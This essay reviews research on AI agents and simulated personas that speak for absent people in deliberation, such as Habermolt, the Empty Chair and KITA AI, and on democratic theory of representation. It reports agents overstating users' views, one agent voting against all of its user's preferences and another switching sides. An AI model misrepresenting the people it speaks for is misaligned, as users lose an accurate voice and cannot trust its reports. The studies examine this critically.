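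In slightly simplified notation, copying requires

π̃(u | x) = π\*(u | x) for every x and u

where x is everything that has happened so far and u is what the members write next. π\* gives the probability of each text when all the members act for themselves, and π̃ gives it when agents replace one or more of them. The outcome standard requires only

E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] = E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ]

Here τ is the mechanism that turns the members' texts into drafts, ω is the final statement, and Q(ω) lists each member's gain from it, such as their agreement score. E is the average over many runs. Jarrett and colleagues prove that an exact copy always meets the outcome standard, though an agent can meet it without being an exact copy. They score an agent by the largest difference between the two sides of the second equation across a chosen set of mechanisms and payoff functions, so a lower score is better.

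This standard can count an agent as equivalent even when it misrepresents a dissenter. Suppose four members of a group support a new bypass, and the fifth, a farmer, objects that it would cut a farm in two. The farmer is away, and the agent writes that it agrees with the draft. If the mediator ignores lone objections, the final statement is the same as if the farmer had objected in person. The farmer would rate it 2 out of 7 in both cases, so the agent counts as equivalent. With a mediator that responds to lone objections, the farmer might have obtained a statement they would rate 4, and the same agent would fall two points short.

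The definition offers some protection, because the score depends on the agent's worst result across a set of mechanisms. If the set includes a mediator that responds to lone objections, the farmer's agent fails. But this protection depends on the tester including such a mediator, and Jarrett and colleagues' experiment used only one mediator. The agent is also compared with what the person would have achieved by attending, so if that is nothing, an agent that achieves nothing meets the standard.

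### Replacing one critique or all of them

The experiment used data from the Habermas Machine research, covering 1,662 episodes (one group discussing one question) and 2,290 participants in groups of three to five. The mediator was the drafting model from that research. Jarrett and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write a participant's critique from the question, the draft and that person's opinion. The models also received the person's opinions and critiques on other questions from the same session. The researchers tested the models on 462 participants whose data they had kept out of training.

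One of these participants accepted a draft on taxing wealth but warned that a severe tax would drive wealthy people abroad. The trained 30-billion-parameter agent also accepted the draft with the same warning. The trained 1-billion-parameter agent accepted it without reservation and wrote that it "captures the nuances of the issue well".

Jarrett and colleagues then had the mediator revise each draft using the agents' critiques, and compared these revisions with ones based on the real critiques. They used a payoff model to predict how much the people whose critiques had been replaced would agree with the revisions. They also had a large language model compare the two revisions, and calculated how far the agents' version fell short of the best possible score.

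| Measure | One critique replaced | All critiques replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted agreement, untrained agents | Significantly lower | Significantly lower |
| Predicted agreement, trained agents | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |
| Shortfall in the comparison, untrained 1-billion-parameter agents | 13% | 30% |

When an agent replaced only one critique, the comparing model rated the revisions about equally, no matter which agent wrote the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues think this is probably because the mediator "disregards outlier critiques". When agents replaced every critique, the quality of the agents mattered more, and the trained 30-billion-parameter agents did notably better than the others.

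The good results with one critique replaced are therefore only weak evidence that an agent would represent a dissenter well. If the mediator drops an unusual objection, the statement will be much the same whether the agent reports that objection faithfully or writes "I agree". A better agent would not help this dissenter, who needs a mediator that takes up lone objections. A dissenter who is present can at least see that the revision left out their point and rank that revision last.

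This observation seems to conflict with Tessler and colleagues' finding that minorities gained influence at the critique stage. Both can be true if the mediator responds when two or three people raise the same objection but not when only one does. Jarrett and colleagues don't report how often the mediator ignored a critique. It cannot have ignored every lone critique, because replacing one person's critique with an untrained agent's text lowered that person's predicted agreement.

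The agents stood in for people only at the critique stage, so every "absent" person had already written an opinion on the question. The agreement scores came from a model, and no participant read a revision based on an agent's critique. If that model worked like the Habermas Machine's preference predictor, which uses only a person's opinion, it would also have missed any concern the person first raised in their critique. Jarrett and colleagues call for human validation and say they trained the agents for simulation, such as trying out a new procedure before real people use it. They do not advocate using the agents as substitutes for human accountability in decisions.

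The agents also depended heavily on the person's own writing. Agents given a person's past opinions and critiques predicted the real critique much better than those given only demographic facts, and adding demographics to the past writing made almost no difference. This approach could help someone who writes an opinion in the morning and misses the afternoon session, but it offers little to someone who has never been asked for their views.

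A further risk of replacing a whole group is that the agents may agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), agents started from the beliefs of real people who had discussed a reasoning problem. Of the human groups, 24% reached full consensus, and the agents did so far more often. The task was not political, but the same tendency would be a serious problem in a system that drafts statements of agreement.

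### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Its developers describe the system and its early results in *Habermolt*. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file called its memory. On a schedule that the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It writes a short opinion on the user's behalf, can propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The site then uses the Schulze method to pick a winner. Users need not know about most of these deliberations. They can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them on the topic.

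An agent's interview with a person can shape the view it is meant to record. In their retrospective *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys, two of the developers, give the example of a proposed social media ban for under-15s. A parent asked about children's mental health will lean towards a ban, but the same parent may lean against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

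Users can edit or withdraw anything the agent has written, or tell it to try again, and the site immediately recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows each user the action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. The model judges this by comparing the action with the agent's memory, so it can catch actions that don't match the memory but can't tell whether the memory itself is wrong.

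When the developers analysed the site, it had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. They measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

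The result suggests that the model falls back on its default tendencies when it lacks information about a user. But the result rests on only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. Varied opinions can also misrepresent users, and the developers did not test whether users agreed with what their agents had written.

Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site revised one of their agent's opinions. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suspect that people don't check their agents when nothing depends on the outcome. A common complaint among those who made corrections was that the agent had overstated their view. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The site's instructions may contribute to the overstatement by requiring agents to open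 with a clear claim and forbidding words such as "however". When another user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

A correction usually updates the agent's memory, which changes what it writes in future. It doesn't fix similar mistakes in deliberations the agent has already joined, so the user has to find and fix those one by one. This work grows as the agent does more for an absent user.

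The developers also tested whether the winning statements represented the agents' users. Two language models acted as judges, using each user's stored profile and opinion to compare each winner with a statement that a single model had written from all the opinions. One judge preferred the Habermolt winner in 62% of clear verdicts and the other in 93%. The large gap makes either figure hard to rely on, and neither judge consulted a user.

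### Whether people can tell if an agent represents them

Habermolt relies on users to notice mistakes, but *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) provides evidence that they may not. Twelve people in the UK each helped build an agent to represent them on home energy. Each participant corrected the agent's description of them, tested it on three scenarios and refined it when its answers were wrong. In a later survey, ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

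Earlier in the same survey, the participants had responded to five new scenarios. Fell put these to the agents separately and did not show the participants the agents' answers. Agreement between people and their agents ranged from complete to almost none, and was highest where most participants gave similar answers. People sometimes chose neither side, but the agents never did. On a proposal to slow down electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent was the one in favour. One participant opposed another proposal because a sick child might be unable to keep warm. That participant's agent supported it, with a general request for safeguards.

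Nobody could have spotted this pattern by looking at one agent. Peng and colleagues reported a similar loss of variety in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, where the models' answers differed less from person to person than the real answers did. Fell argues that taking part in the design encouraged people to trust their agents too much, since they had mostly seen answers they had helped to correct. Some had also changed their own minds to match the agent. The study had twelve participants and used unfamiliar topics, on which people's answers vary from day to day, so it cannot show how common such errors are. But it shows that a user's approval is poor evidence that an agent will represent them on a question they haven't discussed.

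In a Stanford class described in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, thirty students voted on ten shareholder proposals and later trained agents to vote on their behalf. The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Two agents matched all ten votes, and each had been pushed by its student to ask harder questions or to challenge the student's answers. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now well behind the best, so stronger models might do better.

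The class then put the agents into a simulated legislature where they could trade votes for tokens. Students could watch but not intervene. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences without a clear explanation. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most, and the student wondered whether she had taught it what she believed but not how strongly she believed it.

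### A larger test, and unequal influence

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests with real users in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They asked 746 people in the US to divide a budget between four priorities for AI policy, using three methods. In the first, an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in a discussion with four other agents. In the second, the person joined the discussion themselves. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

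On average, participants rated taking part themselves 7.6 out of 10, being represented by an agent 6.9, and the single system 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% appears to come from a questionnaire that participants answered after each process. When participants compared all three processes directly at the end, agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

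Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt it had been "steamrolled". But the other four agents in each discussion represented invented people, so the experiment did not test what happens when agents for real people with opposing interests have to agree.

People's satisfaction with an agent can also differ from how well it serves them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a study by Zhu and colleagues in which more than 200 people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when an AI delegate negotiated for them. This difference is easier to detect in a negotiation than in a group statement because each side's result can be measured.

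People who take part can also change their minds. In Anthis and colleagues' study, participants' preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion, and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. An agent that faithfully repeats what its user said in the interview may therefore defend a position the user would have given up after hearing the arguments.

Anthis and colleagues also examined what gives an agent influence, using thousands of discussions between agents that represented only invented people. In a version that used only Google's models, the final budget overlapped with a represented person's preferred budget by 75.0% on average. The overlap was 68.8% when the budget came from a group where that person had no agent, so having an agent added about 6.2 percentage points.

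An agent's instructions could make a difference half as large. By the study's estimates, telling an agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 added about 3.4 points, and moving it from the most to the least cooperative setting added about 3.1. Stating preferences as numbers and speaking later in each round also helped. In the main version, which used models from five companies, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large had the least. Two absent people with equally accurate agents could therefore have unequal influence because one chose a better model or wrote a pushier prompt.

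People represented by a weaker AI agent might never find out that it served them poorly. In Anthropic's market experiment, *Project Deal*, agents interviewed people about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without checking back. Some people's agents used a strong model and others' used a weaker one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with weaker agents got worse deals and did not notice.

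## Simulated stakeholders for groups with no one present

A digital representative needs a person to interview. If a consultation on rents has recruited no tenants, organisers can still ask a language model to identify who is missing and write as a tenant. The model then produces a persona, a simulated member of a social group based on a description. No tenant has supplied the persona's opinions or is present to correct them.

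### The Empty Chair

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that creates personas during a live discussion. The name comes from a therapy exercise in which an empty chair stands for an absent person. At an earlier student assembly, participants had struggled to voice the concerns of characters assigned to them, so the researchers used GPT-4o instead.

The tool transcribes the discussion as people talk. It sends the model the transcript and a short description of the topic and the group, and asks for three people whose perspectives are missing. The model gives each one a name, age, income, job, political leaning and life story. In the trial, which was about sustainability, the prompt required at least one of the three to have little interest in sustainability, so the model didn't have to work out which kind of opinion the group lacked.

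The participants choose a persona and read what it disagrees with and what it finds missing from the conversation. The model writes these passages in the first person, under instructions not to be "overly polite or positive". The model can also write a question the persona might ask an expert.

Fulay and Roy tried the tool with 19 undergraduates at a three-day assembly on their university's climate commitments. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about the subject. University staff and local residents were absent. In groups of four or five, the students spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts and another half-hour using the tool.

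In a survey afterwards, apparently on a seven-point scale, the students gave average ratings of 6.16 to the statement that the tool sparked discussion of missing perspectives, 5.61 to its usefulness and 5.42 to the questions it wrote. Several personas were small-business owners worried about costs, and one asked how the university could help businesses adopt sustainable practices "without imposing additional costs". The students then recommended a question about affordable measures for smaller institutions and another about how university policy affects nearby businesses.

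They left out most of the tool's questions, which some found too general or too similar to their own. This may be partly because the model is prompted to keep questions "relatively general".

The trial had no control group. The students might have thought of small businesses anyway in another half-hour of discussion, or if a facilitator had asked who was missing. Their reported empathy for people who disagreed with them rose from 4.84 to 5.53, but they had also spent the day in other discussions. Fulay and Roy did not ask any business owners or university staff whether the personas reflected their concerns.

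One student warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices by acting as "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". The student suggested that it list missing points instead of presenting characters. Others liked the characters because their life stories made abstract concerns feel real. Fulay and Roy add that a poorly written persona could make participants think less of the real group's case.

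### KITA AI

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policymakers in which personas conduct the whole debate, whereas people deliberated in the Empty Chair trial. The system's first module takes a policy scenario and lists the affected parties, each with a demographic profile and a system of values. A language model can propose the list, or the user can supply it.

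The personas then make proposals and object to one another's. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and unanswered objections count as conceded. The software records these moves as a graph and works out which proposals survive the objections. It then reports the likely outcomes of each position under several value systems, including the UN Sustainable Development Goals. If the personas still disagree, its report sets out the disagreement instead of recommending a single policy.

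A report of this kind can keep an objection that a consensus text would leave out. But it can include only the parties on the original list, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that "a missing voice cannot be recovered downstream". The rule that unanswered objections count as conceded could make an omission worse. If the list has no tenants, an objection to rent controls may be treated as conceded because no tenant was included to answer it.

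Mayoral-Macau and colleagues caution policymakers against treating the results as consultation with the population, and say that experts should interpret the arguments. Their paper describes the design but does not compare the personas with real stakeholders.

### Flattening and caricature

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson made that comparison for 16 demographic identities in the United States, using free-text answers from 3,200 people. Some participants wrote as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. They then checked whether four language models, when given personas from these groups, wrote answers closer to those of the members or those of the imitators.

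Online text that mentions a group is often written by outsiders, so the personas were expected to resemble outsiders' imitations of the group. When asked what life is like for someone with impaired vision, the personas were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Asked about immigration, one persona with impaired vision mentioned not being able to "visually observe the nuances" of the border. A sighted person might well invent that line, but it has little to do with anyone's opinion on immigration.

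Wang and colleagues also found flattening: the simulated members of a group differed too little from one another. When they sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Its non-binary personas often wrote about having their pronouns ignored, while real participants gave more varied accounts, including one who used both "he" and "they". Raising the model's randomness setting did not make its answers as varied as the human ones, even when it was set so high that the text became incoherent.

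The models date from 2023, and more recent work has added evidence of caricature, in which a simulation exaggerates the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with two large surveys. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% among the simulated personas.

Flattening and caricature can be the same mistake. Suppose 55% of tenants and 45% of homeowners oppose a new bypass. If every tenant persona opposes it and every homeowner persona supports it, the model has removed the disagreement within each group and widened the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 100.

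Simulated differences between groups can be too large or too small, depending on the prompt. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared how much simulated and real answers varied between countries. Personas given only a country produced 184% to 501% of the real variation, while personas with detailed profiles produced 14% to 59%, perhaps partly because the researchers drew the details without regard to country. An organiser could therefore make an absent group look extreme or ordinary by changing the persona's description, without learning anything new about the group.

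### Tests of 2026 models

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 Korean personas eight policy choices from national surveys. Their main model was GPT-6-sol. The results for four of the choices follow.

| Choice | Personas choosing the first option | Survey respondents choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible work for parents, or higher parental-leave benefits | 100% | 61% |
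| Looser income limits for housing loans, or special provisions for young families | 98% | 53% |
| Tax benefits for families, or cash support | 11% | 56% |
| Stronger environmental penalties, or voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |

Across demographic groups, the personas were off by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons between two groups, they correctly identified the group more in favour 49 times and chose the wrong one 51 times, with 10 ties. None of the six models tested identified the correct group in a majority of comparisons.

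Adding age, sex, education and region reduced the average error on the eight questions from 41 points to 30, but a full life story did not reduce it further, leaving it at 31. The life stories that students liked in the Empty Chair may therefore make a persona more convincing without making it more accurate.

Jang and colleagues also recreated a 2017 Korean deliberation on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among human panel members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57% at the start and 59% at the end. With all six models, most of the agents that took a side ended up in favor of stopping construction. The agents' final positions were similar when they couldn't see one another's arguments, so most of the change did not come from the discussion.

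The agents did better at comparing groups. When real demographic or political groups differed by more than five points at the start, the models usually identified the group more in favour of the reactors, though their estimates of support were still 10 to 32 points off. Knowing each person's party may have helped. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning throughout, so current models might do better with it on.

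*Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) points to the same weakness. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and several smaller models on questions about happiness, politics, religion and trust. The median score for matching each group's answers was 0.83 out of 1, but a simple benchmark that gave every group the same average answers did at least as well in 157 of 164 tests. The median score for showing which groups resembled each other and which differed was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship to the real pattern.

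Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for individuals whom a simulated population leaves out. For each real person, they found the persona with the most similar answers to 100 questions. For the people who were hardest to match, they then compared the distance to the nearest persona with the usual distance between real people. A ratio of 1 would mean the personas covered the population as well as another human sample. The six main models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, worse than artificial respondents whose answers were each drawn separately from the survey totals. Stronger models and more reasoning improved some scores, but none of the scores matched that of a statistical model that also used the correlations between answers.

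Both of those alternatives were fitted to the survey data, which gave them an advantage. Chen and colleagues found a similar result with a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. No language model predicted individuals more accurately than the table, and on cross-cultural values the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. Organisers who have a survey of the absent group would do better to use it than to simulate the group, and without a survey they cannot tell whether the simulation is right.

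### The Deliberative Deficit

*The Deliberative Deficit* examines whether AI agents can reason together about contested questions as citizens do. It uses 1,980 sessions of five agents each, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The sessions used 11 combinations of models, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a third of the sessions, the agents only filled in a survey twice, to show how much their answers changed without discussion.

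Its main measure is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for human assemblies. Before and after a discussion, each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks several policies. The index checks whether people who weigh the considerations alike also prefer similar policies:

DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

The sum covers all n pairs of participants. For participants i and j, ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, and ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) is the correlation between their policy rankings. If these are 0.6 and 0.5 for every pair, the difference is 0.1 and the group scores 0.8. If they are 0.6 and −0.2, the difference is 0.8 and the group scores −0.6. A group can score well without agreeing on a policy. For example, correlations of −0.6 and −0.5 would give a score of 0.8, because people who weigh the considerations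 in opposite ways and prefer opposite policies are being consistent.

The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, with an average quality score of 2.94 out of 4 compared with 2.98. But when the agents were prompted to reason together and consider each other's views, discussion raised the DRI by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in human assemblies. The DRI rose most on a local question about a bridge and fell on Swiss healthcare reform and a policy on begging. The agents' initial views were also only about a third as diverse as those in the assemblies.

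A smaller experiment of 60 sessions used personas to add diversity. The researcher sorted real assembly members' answers into five clusters per topic and had a model write a profile of each cluster's most distinctive opinions. The personas started further apart than real participants, with a diversity score of 27.7 compared with about 18.8 in the assemblies. The added diversity did not improve the gain in DRI. The personas came to agree more about the considerations but no more about the policies, whereas in human assemblies agreement on policies rises more.

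*The Deliberative Deficit* concludes that these systems should not represent missing perspectives as participants in their own right, and names the Empty Chair as an example. The persona experiment is weaker support for this than it appears, because its prompt told the agents to adopt their viewpoint "consistently", which may have discouraged them from changing their policy rankings. Jang and colleagues found that agents changed sides much less often when given even a one-line reminder of their starting position.

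The sessions also had no human participants, so they cannot show what happens when one persona contributes to a human discussion. The paper accepts AI tools that suggest considerations a participant might have overlooked, as long as people judge the suggestions. The students used the Empty Chair in a similar way. They discussed the personas' points, rejected most of the questions and put the ones they liked into their own words.

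### Prompting people or entering a view

Organisers could show participants a persona's objection about small businesses and let them decide whether to take it up. Alternatively, they could enter the objection into the drafting system alongside real opinions.

The best argument for entering a simulated view is that leaving a group out is not neutral. Polis in effect counts an absent cluster as agreeing with everything, so even a rough guess at its views might seem better. Entering the view also means that the absent group does not depend on the goodwill of participants, who can ignore a prompt. Some students dismissed personas they thought too self-interested.

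A rough guess helps only if it tends to be more accurate than the assumption it replaces. Models can be fairly accurate about a whole population. When Chen and colleagues asked models for the spread of answers to questions on American attitudes, most came close to the real spread. But organisers would enter a separate view for an absent group because they suspect it differs from everyone else, and the tests of 2026 models suggest that personas are poor at showing how groups differ.

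Simulating a group's views incorrectly can do more damage than leaving them out. If a simulated cluster of tenants wrongly rejects a Polis comment, the comment may drop out of the results even though most real tenants would have supported it.

Simulated stakeholders can also mislead by approving too easily. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions in which agents representing invented people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. The personas were so easily satisfied that every session ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to dividing a budget because the written statements produced too little disagreement to study. If a persona approves almost any reasonable paragraph, its approval is weak evidence of what an absent group would accept, but the record would make it look as if the group had been heard.

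Anyone who adds a persona must also decide how much it should count. In the persona experiment in *The Deliberative Deficit*, the five clusters on energy policy contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, yet each became one agent in a group of five, so one person's outlook counted as much as that of 14 people. Equal weighting may be a good way to explore arguments, but it would badly distort a statement of what the group thinks.

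Using a persona to prompt discussion avoids the problem of how much weight to give its views and depends less on their accuracy. Participants can consider whether a climate policy would raise costs for local shops without knowing how many shopkeepers are worried about it. They can drop the point if it is irrelevant, but they may also drop a good point because they know too little to recognise it. A persona might also never suggest a problem that only local people know about.

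There is also little direct evidence for this use. Besides the Empty Chair trial, *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (2026) reports a pilot in which personas helped people prepare their views when the personas raised a useful blind spot, question or challenge. Separate replies from several personas created extra work when they were not tied to the writing. In *EJAI* (2026), 15 people prepared for a simulated town hall on a proposed data centre using a tool with stakeholder personas and notices of missing data. Neither study shows that personas raise the points absent people would have raised.

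Jang and colleagues found that their agents produced varied arguments on both sides and gave nearly twice as many distinct reasons by the end of a debate as at the start. The researchers consider agents more promising for raising arguments than for simulating a population, but they had no record of real people's arguments to compare with the agents'. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) suggests that future research add agents for underrepresented perspectives to human discussions.

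On present evidence, prompting is the more defensible use, mainly because people can catch some of a persona's mistakes before they reach the statement. It may not require personas with a specified race, gender or disability. Wang and colleagues found that personas based on hobbies and everyday details, or even star signs, could produce as wide a range of responses as demographic ones, with less risk of stereotyping. For a consultation on rents, an organiser could ask a model for the concerns of someone who cannot afford to move, then take the answers to real tenants.

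## What democratic theory says is owed to people who were not heard

Suppose a persona of a tenant raises the same objection that real tenants would have raised, and the drafting system includes it in the group statement. The tenants could agree with the whole statement and still complain that nobody asked them. Whether their complaint is justified depends on whether they had a claim to be heard, and on who or what may speak for them in their absence. Political theorists were debating both questions long before language models were used to draft statements.

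### The boundary problem

A democratic group cannot settle its own membership by voting, because it would first have to decide who may vote. The political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983. He concluded that democracy is a method for making decisions within a group that already exists, so democratic theory cannot determine who should belong to the group. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) gives the example of Northern Ireland. A treaty could go to a vote there alone, across the whole United Kingdom, or in the Irish Republic as well. An Irish nationalist and a Unionist could both be committed democrats and still disagree about who should vote.

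A drafting session has the same problem on a small scale. A unanimous vote among the adults in the Habermas Machine experiments could not have shown that it was fair to leave 16-year-olds out of a debate on lowering the voting age.

Existing borders are a convenient way to decide who gets a vote, but they are hard to justify. Arrhenius imagines the US government holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from a test over Nevada would harm Americans, while fallout from a test near the Mexican border would blow into Mexico. Only Americans vote, and they choose the border. If a country's residents are the right electorate for its decisions, nobody can fault this result.

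### Everyone affected

Under the all-affected principle, people should have some influence over decisions that affect them. Arrhenius defends a version based on people's interests. Icelanders have no claim to a say in the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they do have a claim to a say in which hairspray Waco's teachers use if it destroys the ozone layer.

Whelan objected that the all-affected principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replied that this is a problem only if the principle is used as a practical procedure, and that it can still serve as an ideal for comparing procedures. An organiser who cannot consult everyone affected by a bypass can still ask which of two recruitment plans would come closer to including them all.

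Arrhenius also sketches a definition of influence that is a useful test for AI drafting. A person has some influence over a choice between A and B if, in at least one possible situation, the group chooses A if and only if that person prefers it. By this definition, absent stakeholders have no influence when nothing in the procedure varies with their preferences. Adding a persona does not help, because the model would write the same text whatever actual tenants wanted. A digital representative can give a person influence if a change in that person's views would change what the representative writes.

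Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle of giving a say to everyone affected by a decision includes far more people than its supporters had assumed. They usually had in mind the people affected by the decision a group actually makes. But that decision depends on who takes part, so organisers would need to know the outcome before they could choose the participants. Goodin's solution is to include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome. The possible outcomes depend on the agenda, which also depends on who takes part, so he concludes that nearly everyone in the world has a claim to a say in nearly every decision.

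A consultation on a bypass shows why the argument is hard to dismiss. If organisers invite only people who live near the proposed route, they narrow the choice before the discussion begins, because they leave out people who live near an alternative route and people who would benefit if the council spent the money on buses.

Some critics see this as a reason to abandon the principle, since a rule that includes everybody cannot draw a boundary. Others would give people influence in proportion to their stake, so that a distant taxpayer would count for less than someone whose garden the road would cross. Goodin (2011) accepts that everybody is included, and holds in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal democracy could extend the vote to anyone at all, provided it limited what people may vote on.

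*Global democracy* (Goodin, 2010) acknowledges that politicians dismiss "one person one vote for all affected" as wildly unrealistic, but points out that individual countries also widened the franchise late, after earlier steps had limited rulers' arbitrary power and made them accountable. By analogy, people left out of a group statement might be owed protection from its misuse and an explanation of how it was written, long before anyone can include them all.

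### Everyone subject to the decision

A rival view, the all-subjected principle, holds that only people who must obey a decision have a claim to take part in it. This principle is narrower and easier to apply. Arrhenius considers it too narrow because Swedish law does not bind Danes, so they would have no claim to take part in Swedish decisions about nuclear plants, even one just across the water from Copenhagen.

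The two principles often agree about absent stakeholders, but not always.

| Absent people | Decision | Affected by it? | Subject to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult residents nobody sampled | A national law | Usually | Yes |
| 16- and 17-year-olds | Lowering the voting age | Yes | Yes |
| Asylum seekers still abroad | Easier entry to Britain | Yes | Disputed |
| People in Copenhagen | Safety rules for a Swedish nuclear plant | Yes | No |
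| People not yet born | Climate policy | Yes | Not yet |

Asylum seekers are a disputed case because they are not members of the state, but its officials will use force to keep them out if the rules require it. Some theorists argue that such coercion gives them the same claim that a duty to obey would.

A group statement usually binds nobody. Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine's output as a proposal for people to criticise, refine, and accept or reject, and say it should not become binding policy on its own. On a strict reading of the all-subjected principle, nobody would then have a claim until a council or parliament acted on the text. That seems too lenient, since a statement that opens with "We believe" also attributes a belief to people. Somebody whom a policy neither binds nor affects can still object to being counted among its supporters. This objection is more like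 a complaint about being misquoted than one about being denied a vote, and organisers can easily meet it by stating who "we" are.

Unsampled adults have a claim under both principles, but a fair lottery might satisfy it. Arrhenius mentions a theory of democracy as equal chances to affect the outcome. If organisers drew an assembly of 200 at random from the UK's roughly 54 million adults, each adult would have about a 1 in 270,000 chance of being selected. This treats everyone equally but gives each person almost no influence. Organisers cannot appeal to equal chances when they screened people out, such as those who could not help write the public constitution for a language model because they had not recently read about AI.

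### Actual and hypothetical agreement

Habermas, after whom DeepMind's researchers named their system, set a stricter standard than an equal chance. Tessler and colleagues quote the condition that "no one capable of making a relevant contribution has been excluded". This includes people outside the electorate, since a Danish engineer who understands reactor safety could contribute to the Swedish debate. If 1,000 tenants would all make the same point about eviction, hearing one of them could be enough to meet the condition, but organisers would have to ask a good number of them before they could know that the rest had nothing to add.

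Habermas also held that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion. He argued that nobody can work out alone what everyone could agree to, because people find out what they can accept by exchanging reasons with others who see the matter differently. This was his objection to Rawls's thought experiment, which asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

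The Habermas Machine's simulated election relies on hypothetical agreement, which does participants limited harm because they later cast real votes. If the software predicted how an absent tenant would vote, no real vote would follow, and the prediction would be the only record of that tenant's consent.

Theorists disagree about how much hypothetical consent is worth. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract does not bind anyone, because it is not a contract at all. That people would have agreed to some terms is at most a sign that the terms are fair. A preference predictor gives an even weaker sign, because it estimates what someone would accept, not what it is reasonable to ask of them. A tenant who fears eviction, for example, may accept poor terms because they expect nothing better. The predictor could correctly predict the tenant's vote, and the terms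 would still be unfair.

It is reasonable to rely on hypothetical consent when nobody can obtain actual consent, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient, but that justification doesn't apply to an organiser who could have telephoned the tenants.

### Authorisation, accountability and acting for others

Even people with a strong claim to be heard may have to rely on somebody else to speak for them. The standard account of representation comes from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representing as making present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the account's main parts. Authorisation is how a representative obtains the position, such as through an election. Accountability is the ability of the people represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, or at least to get a response. How well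 the representative serves them is separate from both, and depends on what Pitkin calls substantive acting for others, which means promoting people's interests while remaining responsive to their wishes.

Pitkin thought a representative could act without following instructions, but the people represented must be capable of judging for themselves. The representative should act so that each person "does not object to what is done in his name", and owes a good reason to anyone who does object.

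Tenants have not authorised a statement drafted without them, and nobody is accountable to them for it. The statement could still promote their interests if other participants understood them well. But Pitkin's full standard would also require the organisers to be willing to revise the text, or justify it, when tenants objected.

A digital representative does better on authorisation, because its user sets it up and can correct it or switch it off. It is accountable only as far as the user checks what it writes, and few Habermolt users seem to have done so. With a persona, the organisers create it, judge its performance and can delete it, while the tenants it is supposed to represent can do none of this.

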